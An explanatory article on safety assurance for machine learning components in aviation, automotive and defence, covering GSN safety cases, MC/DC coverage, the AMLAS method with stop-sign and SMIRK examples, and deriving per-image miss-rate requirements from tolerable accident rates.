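# Safety assurance for machine learning components in defence and other regulated sectors

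## Safety cases, and why learned components are hard to fit into them

Safety assurance means establishing, before anyone depends on a system, justified confidence that it will not cause unacceptable harm. Aircraft, medical devices, nuclear plants and weapons all go through some version of it, and someone other than the developer, usually a regulator or a defence ministry, decides whether the system may enter service. Over several decades, engineers have worked out how to do this for ordinary software. Their methods rely heavily on a person having written each line and being able to explain what it is for. This is not true of a learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing of its inputs and outputs.

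### Hazards, levels and approvals

A hypothetical industrial oven can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its controller cuts the heater if the chamber gets too hot or if someone opens the door. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a live heating element behind an open door. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A failure rate is how often a part fails, per hour of use or per demand. A manufacturer can measure the door switch's failure rate by cycling a few hundred switches until they break.

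Software does not wear out, so there is no equivalent test for the controller's program. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, published by NASA, that the statistical quality methods that work for physical devices do not carry over to software. They warn that any conclusion about a program's quality is dangerous unless every possible input has been tried. Industries therefore grade the rigour of the development work, and call the grade an assurance level. Civil aviation uses design assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system sets the level for each piece of software, which determines the objectives the developer has to meet.

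Verification checks a product against its requirements; Hayhurst and colleagues phrase the question as "are we building the system right?" Validation checks the requirements themselves. If an oven's controller is required to cut the heater at 900 °C when the requirement should have been 300 °C, and it does cut the heater at 900 °C, the oven passes verification but fails validation. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable rules.

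Authorities can reach that finding in different ways. In a rule-based approval, the authority publishes its requirements in advance and the developer shows compliance with each one. This suits settled technology, because the people who wrote the rules have already worked out most of what makes it safe. In an approval based on a safety case, the developer explains why this particular system is acceptably safe, and the authority judges the explanation. This allows approval of technology that the rule-writers did not foresee, but a developer can also write a persuasive case for an unsafe system. Most regimes mix the two approaches. Civil aviation software relies more on rules, and British defence relies more on safety cases.

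### A safety case in five boxes

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The working group, part of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club, maintains the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for such arguments that researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends a simple structure, with a top-level claim and progressively more detailed levels of arguments and evidence beneath it.

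A minimal GSN argument for the oven needs five nodes.

- G1, a goal (a rectangle, holding a claim): "The oven is acceptably safe to operate."
- C1, a context, attached to the side of G1: "Indoor factory use by trained staff."
- S1, a strategy (a parallelogram, describing a step of reasoning), below G1: "Argument over each identified hazard."
- G2, a second goal, below S1: "The controller cuts heater power within one second of the chamber passing 300 °C or the door opening."
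- Sn1, a solution (a circle, pointing to a piece of evidence), below G2: "Cut-out test report."

Solid arrows from G1 to S1 to G2 to Sn1 mean "supported by". A hollow arrow from G1 to C1 means "in the context of", and that context applies to everything below G1. An arrow can go from a strategy to a goal, but not directly from a strategy to a solution. This restriction is useful because the author has to write down the specific claim that a test report supports.

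A full case would have a goal like G2 for every hazard. It would probably also have an assumption attached to S1, "All credible hazards have been identified". In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. If everyone forgot that the oven can leak gas, the diagram would still be well-formed, but G1 would be false. The working group says explicitly that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not make the argument true. GSN is useful because a reviewer can point to a box and ask why one second is fast enough.

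### How conventional software supports its claims

Sn1 is useful only if the tests behind it were thorough, which is hard to show for software. Aviation has the most explicit method for showing this. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues is about DO-178B, the airborne software standard that DO-178C has since replaced.

Developers start from what the system must do and refine it into high-level software requirements. They refine those into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly, and then write the code. At each step they record links in both directions. This traceability lets a reviewer follow any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, or follow any line of code back to the requirement it serves. Testers write tests from the requirements, and a first analysis confirms that every requirement has tests for both normal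 and abnormal inputs.

A tester working from a requirement does not know how the program implements it, because programmers can meet one requirement in several ways. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of doubling a number, which can be coded as two times *y*, as *y* plus *y*, or as *y* divided by a half. Requirements-based tests also cannot reveal code that serves no requirement. So a second analysis measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the program's internal structure those tests exercised.

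The oven's controller contains the statement "if *too hot* or *door open*, then cut the power." The test "too hot or door open" is a decision, and each of its two parts is a condition. Three measures of coverage apply to this statement, each stricter than the last.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that suffice for the oven | Levels that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | Hot with door open | A, B, C |
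| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | Hot with door closed; cool with door closed | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | Hot with door closed; cool with door open; cool with door closed | A |

Statement coverage is weak. A single test with the oven hot and the door open runs every statement and turns the power off, but it would do the same if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". The two tests used for decision coverage catch that mistake, because one of them has a hot oven with the door closed, and the faulty controller would leave the power on. But neither test opens the door, so a controller that ignores the door entirely would also pass.

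MC/DC closes this gap by comparing pairs of tests to show that each condition affects the outcome independently. Only the temperature changes between the first and third tests, and only the door changes between the second and third. The outcome changes in both cases.

Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough, but *n* independent conditions have 2ⁿ combinations, whereas MC/DC needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. With 36 conditions, testing every combination at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests.

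Coverage is a measurement that engineers take after testing from the requirements, though people often mistake it for a way of testing. Its main use is to show what is missing. Suppose a technician once added a routine that disables the oven's cut-out while someone holds down two buttons, and never removed it. No requirement mentions the routine, so no requirements-based test triggers it, and the coverage report lists its lines as never run. Somebody then has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

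Any additional tests needed to make those lines run should also come from the requirements, according to guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote. A tester who works from the code instead would tend to take whatever it does as the correct answer, and a test that starts from the code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

### What training breaks

Suppose that, instead of a door switch, the oven has a camera and a neural network trained to recognise a hand in the opening. G1, C1 and S1, at the top of the GSN argument, can stay as they are. The difficulty is lower down, in G2 and the evidence for it.

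Aviation engineers have written the fullest account of this problem. In 2019 the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, set up a joint committee on AI, which EUROCAE calls WG-114 and SAE calls G-34. By early 2021 it had more than 500 members, including regulators, according to *EUROCAE WG114*, a keynote by its leaders, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021). The committee's first product was a Statement of Concerns, issued in April 2021 as EUROCAE's ER-022 and SAE's AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). The committee compared the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with typical machine learning development, and looked for places where the two do not fit. Warwick summarised the result for Aviation Week in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying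 AI*, writing that the existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

The first difficulty is writing low-level requirements. "Cut the power when a hand is in the opening" is a reasonable high-level requirement, but the low-level version would have to describe a hand in terms of pixels. Nobody can write that description, which is why the developer turned to training. Gabreau and colleagues use pedestrian detection as their example of a task that is difficult to specify. Training produces a large set of weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The program that runs the network is still ordinary code, but it traces only to the requirement to run a network, and the same code would run a network trained for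 a different task.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about the standard that the committee went on to draft, summarises the Statement's gap by contrasting machine learning with conventional engineering. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge that people have written down as requirements and models. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model. The model's low-level design also does not trace directly to functional needs, because a machine developed it.

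If the training images define a hand for the network, they serve as part of the specification. Gabreau and colleagues list how datasets may contribute to the specification among the open problems. If every hand in the images is bare but the factory's staff wear gloves, a network that ignores gloved hands has made no mistake when judged against the data. To call the dataset wrong, an engineer needs a requirement that exists independently of it, so the problem of writing one remains.

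Errors in a learned component are also different in kind. A programmer who finds a conventional bug can correct the faulty code and check the correction. A network that misses one hand in every thousand test images has no faulty line to repair, and retraining it may fix the missed hand while altering the answers on other images. Such a network still does not behave at random. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, stress that a model's outputs are consistent with the data that shaped it and that similar inputs get consistent responses. The developer can offer a measured error rate, which holds for inputs like those in the test set, but the factory may not supply such inputs. G2 as it stands says without qualification that the power will be cut, so it has no place for an error rate or for the uncertainty about whether that rate will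 hold in the factory.

Structural coverage works least well for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, observe that a single test case can reach 100% coverage of a network, since every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. A typical network runs as a few loops of multiplication and addition, and often the only branch inside them is a check on whether a number is above zero. For one image, the check runs on thousands of numbers, some positive and some negative, so the decision comes out both ways almost at once. The decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more. One image therefore satisfies the strictest measure in the aviation standard, and the measure can't distinguish a thorough set of tests from a worthless one.

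This matters most for behaviour that nobody asked for. The technician's forgotten routine showed up in the coverage report as lines that never ran. But if a network has somehow learned to ignore hands whenever a yellow sticker is in view, the report will show no gaps, because that behaviour is spread across weights that take part in every computation.

The Statement of Concerns is a consensus document, which the committee based on a reading of standards rather than on experiments. Many committee members work for companies that want to sell machine learning to airlines, although that interest would, if anything, lead them to understate the gap. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA and its European counterpart EASA have both endorsed the Statement's concerns but disagree about how to respond. The points about traceability and coverage follow from how networks work, so they apply equally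 to a weapon or an infusion pump. The Statement is much less help on what should replace the missing evidence, a question it was not meant to address.

One candidate is internal-structure testing, meaning any test that uses a network's weights or activations as well as its inputs and outputs. An activation is the number a unit produces for a given input. Some methods count how many patterns of activation a test set has reached, as a substitute for the coverage measures that no longer work. Others investigate what particular units or weights respond to, and might in principle reveal the effect of the yellow sticker before anyone brings one near the oven. Gabreau and colleagues hold that trusting a model involves "opening the box" to a degree that matches its intended use. As with tests written from code, looking inside a network can at best show what it computes, and engineers still need a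 requirement to judge whether that is acceptable.

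## Building the argument for a learned component

The oven argument failed at G2 because the claim required a cut-off without exception and the network could support only an error rate. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is one thorough attempt to fix this problem. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development. Each stage has a GSN pattern, a ready-made piece of argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the method and works through an example, a network that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car's camera.

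| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements on the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model; results of checking them | The measurable requirements capture the safety requirements |
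| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; three separate data sets; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | Measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The way the team developed the model was sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; data the developers never used | Test results, sometimes proofs | The model meets each requirement on new inputs |
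| 6. Deployment | The verified model; system and platform descriptions | A log of assumptions; integration test results | The installed component still meets its safety requirements |

### A stop-sign detector in six stages

In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the car needs from the detector before they consider neural networks. The car could drive through a junction at speed if the detector misses a stop sign, or stop suddenly in front of other traffic if it reports one that isn't there. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the detector to find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

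The pattern for this stage explicitly assumes that the system safety process gave the component the right requirements. If that process missed a hazard, the car can be unsafe even when the rest of the argument is sound. AMLAS therefore needs to be used with guidance that covers the whole vehicle. The York group's own guidance is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), though Paterson and colleagues also accept a sector standard. The assumption about requirements becomes a claim in the vehicle's safety case, with its own argument and evidence. Engineers working on the whole vehicle also decide how much the detector has to achieve alone. Hawkins and colleagues note that a redundant conventional component can reduce what is required of the learned one.

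The second stage turns safety requirements about metres and missed signs into requirements that a model's developers can measure. The detector draws a box around each sign, and developers score the boxes by mean average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how closely the boxes fit. In the example, a score of at least 0.90 replaces all three safety requirements. A second requirement is that the model meets this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

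Relying on a single score looks like the weakest part of the example. A detector can make up for missed signs with few false alarms, so someone has to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees the 95%, the 1% and the 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues describe a check only for the distance. They need to show that a box good enough to pass the score also meets the distance requirement, but they propose to show that a box poor enough to fail the score also fails that requirement. They do list precise metrics for safety requirements among their open questions.

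The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The example's images come from Germany, so staff have to remove those with signs that British roads do not use. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team makes up the shortfall with synthetic ones. Completeness is harder to achieve because the conditions listed in the second stage have 1,728 combinations, and the example calls for samples of every viable one. Even then, the list includes only the conditions that the domain experts thought of.

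For the fourth stage, the team picks YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and starts training from the weights of a network previously used in a truck's perception system. It trains many candidates and chooses the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. The pattern includes a claim that the model's parameters are appropriate, supported only by the development log, where developers record their choices and reasons. The log can show that reusing the truck's weights was a sensible way to save effort, but it can't show what else the truck's network had learned.

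People independent of the developers carry out verification, using a data set full of difficult cases such as obscured signs in fog and low light. Testing can't cover everything, so AMLAS also allows mathematical proof. In the example, a tool called DeepCert determines how much simulated fog can be added to the verification images before the network misclassifies them. In an illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5, so the robustness claim holds if the car never meets thicker fog. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs do not yet scale to many industrial networks.

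Finally, the car's computer runs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision, so engineers repeat the verification on that hardware. For this stage, the 2021 guidance concentrated on integrating the model and testing the result. The 2025 version adds a log of deployment assumptions and a claim that someone will detect and manage violations of them in service, which involves the monitors covered in a later section. The addition is useful because deployment can expose hazards that nobody listed, as happened when a team applied AMLAS to a prostate cancer diagnosis tool. The tool could give a correct positive result with a map that marked too little tissue, and the team had to go back to the hazard analysis behind the first stage.

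### SMIRK, a complete case in the open

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues worked without the York team that wrote AMLAS, and published the code, the images and all 34 documents that the 2021 guidance prescribes. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLO network of about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes if the first network finds a pedestrian, the second accepts the image, and the detection passes a few common-sense rules.

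Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the component is meant to work, as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The two remaining hazards are missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that isn't one.

The simulator has eight human figures. Developers trained the network on three of them and used two for internal tests. Engineers from another company verified it on the remaining three, using 208,884 images.

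| Requirement | Limit applied | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the pedestrian network fails the third requirement. Adding the anomaly detector fixes that, but the detector also rejects real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rise almost eighteenfold. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. Their written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of five-frame runs, whereas their results apply a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit.

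The averages hide a more serious problem with one pedestrian. Of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly detector added, 2,546 involved the only adult man in the verification set, a construction worker. Borg and colleagues' breakdown by group treats children as the most troublesome, with 0.81% missed within 50 metres. The man probably looked anomalous because none of the three figures used for training was a worker. All the added misses happened within 50 metres. If he appears in about a third of the close-range images, as he does in the whole set, the component missed him there roughly 8% of the time. That exceeds the 7% limit, and the component is separately required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

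The team ran 25 pedestrian scenarios in simulation, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values appeared at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres from the car, too close for it to stop. In 13 further scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, SMIRK never braked.

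Those shapes stand in for everything on a road that is not a pedestrian, so the clean result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a deer or a rubbish bin. Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons that simulated training data particularly limit the validity of negative examples. They also exclude deliberate attacks and warn that nobody should ever put SMIRK in a real vehicle. They show that outsiders can complete the method and that the safety case is large even for a nearly empty road, but not whether a case built this way makes a system safer. Paterson and colleagues also point to applications in healthcare and aerospace, but they are still evaluating how effective the method is.

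### Overarching Properties

AMLAS specifies the activities developers should carry out. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began looking for an alternative based on a minimum set of properties, so that any product shown to have them all could be certified. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the three properties the initiative had settled on by 2019.

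- Intent: the functions that the developers defined are correct and complete, judged against the behaviour people actually want.
- Correctness: the implementation performs those functions correctly under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

For the stop-sign detector, intent covers much of what the first two AMLAS stages cover, including the awkward step from 95% of frames to a score of 0.90. Correctness would draw on the same test results and proofs as the fifth stage. The developer has some more freedom in how to produce the evidence, but without the detailed instructions. The white paper describes the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance on their own, and suggests refining them into a set specific to machine learning.

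*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) proposes that developers of aircraft controllers that learn by trial and reward argue the three properties for the learned parts and use existing aviation standards for everything else. The paper likens innocuity to SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), the automotive standard ISO 21448, but the comparison is loose. As Borg and colleagues describe it, SOTIF deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction because the intended function isn't good enough, as when a detector misses signs in fog. Innocuity concerns extra behaviour that nobody intended, such as a detector having learned to ignore any sign with a yellow sticker.

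AMLAS has no equivalent of innocuity. Its claims concern the requirements, the data, the development process and the network's outputs, so a team can complete all six stages without examining the network's activations. Verifiers might catch the sticker if they happen to include stickers under "damage to the sign", but the patterns don't require anyone to argue that the network does nothing else.

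Innocuity does create that obligation, and it is very hard to meet for a network. Because the network's weights trace to no particular requirement, nobody can list the superfluous ones. A developer could instead read "part" as a behaviour and try to show that the network has no dangerous behaviour beyond the intended one, but a finite set of tests can't settle a claim about all possible inputs. If methods exist that are good enough to produce evidence from inside the network, that evidence would clearly belong under this property. Under AMLAS, it would have to support a claim written with other evidence in mind, most naturally the one about the model's parameters, where it would at least supplement the development log.

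### Models that take instructions, and general-purpose models

The stop-sign detector performs one task, and every image has a correct answer. A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines camera images with instructions in ordinary language to produce driving actions, so a passenger can tell the car to overtake or reverse. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa et al., 2026) argues that existing methods miss the hazards this creates. It proposes two new GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts adequate ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern without taking the passenger anywhere.

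Yu and colleagues extend the car industry's usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which record what should happen when the car obeys a harmless instruction. They then divide the argument across nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. Their case study is SimLingo, a driving model that they assess in the CARLA simulator. The approach keeps the link from hazards to claims that AMLAS requires, but a finite list of situations has to cover an unlimited range of possible instructions. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but could be lethal with a child behind the car, so somebody has to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context. Ambiguous and adversarial instructions will probably cause the worst unexpected failures, and Yu and colleagues leave them to future work.

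Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct label, rather than for large language models. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and describe three difficulties with general-purpose models. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. There is often no correct answer to score its output against. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it.

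These changes cause the most problems in the second to fifth of the six stages. The second stage needs a measurable requirement, and bounding-box overlap cannot measure whether a model handled a vague request well. The third needs control over the training data, which a company that rents its model does not have. The development log of the fourth stage, if one exists, belongs to the supplier. In the fifth, it is hard to show even that the verification data are independent, because the tests may already be in a training set that nobody outside the supplier can inspect. The first and last stages are less affected. Engineers can still begin from the hazards of a particular use, although they can no longer describe everything the component can do. They can also treat each update as a new deployment and repeat the tests, provided they know an update has happened.

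Lee and colleagues respond with templates that allow other kinds of claim and argument. A developer may argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that it is no worse than the people or system it would replace. They illustrate the approach with a government system that evaluates tenders. Such a comparison is practical, but its value depends on the baseline, which Lee and colleagues point out may never have been certified either. Their list of acceptable evidence includes mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a model works inside. They also write that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal terms, so developers can offer little of this evidence for now.

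## Turning a hazard into a requirement the model can be tested against

The stop-sign detector had to find 95% of signs, and SMIRK had to find 93% of pedestrians. Figures like these are useful only if somebody can explain why they are high enough. To do that, they have to start from the accident rate people will tolerate, then work out how much of that rate the model may account for.

### From an accident rate to a miss rate

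Take an invented driverless truck that hauls stone around a quarry. Its owner and the regulator will tolerate one collision in a million hours. The truck meets an obstacle about once every ten hours, or 0.1 times an hour. A neural network looks for obstacles in camera images, and a separate backup stops the truck if the network misses one. The backup fails once in every 100 times the truck needs it. A collision requires an encounter, a miss and a backup failure, so the three figures multiply:

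collision rate = encounters per hour × chance of a miss × chance that the backup fails

With the numbers filled in, 0.000001 = 0.1 × chance of a miss × 0.01. The network may therefore miss at most one obstacle in every 1,000 encounters.

This multiplication assumes that the backup fails independently of the network. If dust blinds both, the backup will fail on far more than one in 100 of the obstacles the network misses. In the worst case, the backup catches none of them, and the network itself must miss no more than one obstacle in 100,000.

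*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes a fuller version that BMW used for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. Engineers multiply the rate of a scenario, such as a car cutting in, by the probabilities that the system reacts wrongly, that this leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. They start from an acceptable injury rate and solve for the highest probability of a wrong reaction they can allow. If that requirement is too demanding, they can narrow the conditions in which the system operates, which often reduces risk the most.

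It also matters whether sensors fail independently. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the combined system should fail about once in 90,000 encounters. If the sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians, the same data could support a failure rate no better than about one in 500.

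### Misses that come together

The quarry truck's camera takes ten images of each obstacle while there is still time to brake, and the network misses the obstacle only if it fails on all ten. The developers want a limit on the failure rate for a single image, because that is the rate they usually measure.

If the errors are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is the chance of one failure raised to the tenth power. For that to equal one in 1,000, the chance of one failure must be about 50%. If the errors are fully correlated, the network either detects the obstacle in all ten images or misses it in all ten, so the limit per image is the same as the limit per obstacle, 0.1%. This is about 500 times stricter than the limit for independent errors, although the safety target is the same.

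A network with a higher score can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose one network misses the obstacle in 40% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. It misses all ten images of about one obstacle in 9,500, which is well within the limit. A second network misses the obstacle in only 1% of images, but whenever it misses one image of an obstacle, it misses all ten. It therefore overlooks one obstacle in 100, and the truck has a collision every 100,000 hours.

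Overall accuracy is even less informative. At ten images a second, the camera produces 36,000 images an hour, and on average only one of them shows an obstacle. A network that never reports an obstacle would be right on 99.997% of images.

Real detectors fall between the two extremes. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue that detections close together in time are highly correlated because they depend on lasting factors, such as an object's distance or colour. They describe a distant car that a laser-based detector loses for three successive readings. Tracking software that assumes independent misses, at a rate of 5%, would put the chance that the car is still there at about 11%, while software that allows misses to persist would put it at 87.5%. Those percentages come from assumed settings, but the software that allows misses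 to persist also performed better with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tested on recorded driving data.

Some misses are momentary. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) concerns objects that a detector misses in one frame but finds in the frames before and after. These misses matter much less for safety than longer ones. In a simulation of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

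A requirement for the truck should therefore limit how often the network misses an obstacle for the whole time available to brake. *The missing link* (2021) shows how to include such a requirement in a safety case. For each dangerous sequence of errors, the case gives a formula that calculates an upper limit on the sequence's probability from the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. In one such sequence, a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, and the automated car may misjudge its speed and turn left in front of it. The formula can differ between operating conditions, and it must include any assumption about correlation so that a reviewer can challenge that assumption.

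### Braking for a No Entry sign

Aviation engineers traditionally assign failure rates to hardware and assurance levels to software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) also assigns a failure rate to a learned component. Pai's example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to detect No Entry signs in camera images. He analyses only the part that alerts the crew. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so the safety assessment treats a faulty alert as a minor failure and allows one per 1,000 flight hours.

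A fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, allocates 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, mainly because an average flight passes two signs.

The next step is to work out how many images the network has in which to detect a sign. The system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or slightly more than a second, for detection. The system bases its decision on 12 images. It confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them, consecutive or not, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

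If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*)

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are the misses. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin, which requires a recall (the share of real signs that the network detects) of at least 90%. At exactly 10%, the calculated failure rate is about 5 in 100,000.

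Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and defends the calculation in two ways. He argues that random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so the requirements are a valid minimum. This argument fails because, if the misses are fully correlated, a network with 90% recall overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. He also argues, more convincingly, that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated images and check it against the original limit of 2 in 10,000. But then the check against that limit protects the aircraft, and the 90% is mainly a target for developers.

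The derivation also assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other object that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. It does not yet cover false alarms, and Pai says this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### Misses and false alarms

False alerts matter because designers can trade them against misses. By the same formula, the network could miss the sign in only about 8% of images if the rule required seven detections, but in about 17% if it required five. Requiring five therefore makes a weaker network acceptable, but it also makes false alerts more likely. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 10% of images that contain none, independently, requiring seven detections would produce a false alert in about 5 of every 100,000 sets of 12 images, and requiring five would produce one in about 400. An aircraft passes only two signs per flight and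 spends most of its taxiing time with no sign ahead, so there are many more opportunities for a false alert than for a miss.

The two errors also have different consequences. A false alert to the crew is a nuisance, although pilots may start to ignore the system if false alerts are frequent. If the system brakes automatically, a false alarm could injure someone in the cabin. A single score such as accuracy does not weight the errors by these consequences. It is safer to set separate limits, with misses counted per encounter and false alarms per hour, and to base each limit on the harm that error could cause.

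In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask developers for evidence that a metric suits the problem, relates to the requirements of the wider system, and takes account of the component's architecture. Pai's example shows why the architecture matters, since changing the confirmation rule from seven detections to five doubles the misses the network is allowed.

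### Writing down the operating conditions

All these figures depend on where the system operates. A network misses more obstacles in difficult images, so its overall miss rate depends on how often those images turn up. Suppose the quarry truck's network misses 0.05% of obstacles in clear air and 2% in dust. If one encounter in 100 happens in dust, the network misses about 0.07% overall and meets its limit of 0.1%. If one in ten happens in dust, it misses about 0.25% and fails, even though neither the network nor the list of possible conditions has changed.

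An ODD therefore needs to state both the limits of conditions and how often they occur. Agogino and colleagues also separate ordinary inputs from edge and corner cases, which lie at the extremes of the permitted values and their combinations. These cases may be too rare to affect average performance, so testers have to look for them deliberately.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, write an ODD as a table for a system that warns pilots about other aircraft and uses neural networks to compress a large table of recommended manoeuvres. Following EASA guidance, they first describe the conditions for the whole system and then derive an ODD for the learned component. The whole system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that recommends climbing or descending only needs the difference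 in altitude between the two aircraft. If each aircraft moves towards the other's altitude at 5,000 feet a minute, they close 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the network considers. This gives the third row below, taken from a table of 16 attributes.

| Attribute | Include or exclude | Range | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of other aircraft | Include | Aeroplane | Constant | Radio broadcast from the aircraft |
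| Vertical speed of other aircraft | Include | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | Blank | Radio broadcast from the aircraft |
| Relative altitude | Include | −10,000 to 10,000 feet | Blank | Blank |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Include | 0 to 60 seconds | Blank | Blank |
| Pilot's reaction time | Include | 0 seconds | Constant | Blank |

The format makes doubtful assumptions and omissions easy to find. A reviewer can object to the last row, for example, because no pilot reacts in zero seconds. Werner and colleagues criticise an earlier ODD for a similar system because it had only six attributes and did not mention the type of aircraft, so developers could have included helicopters in the training data.

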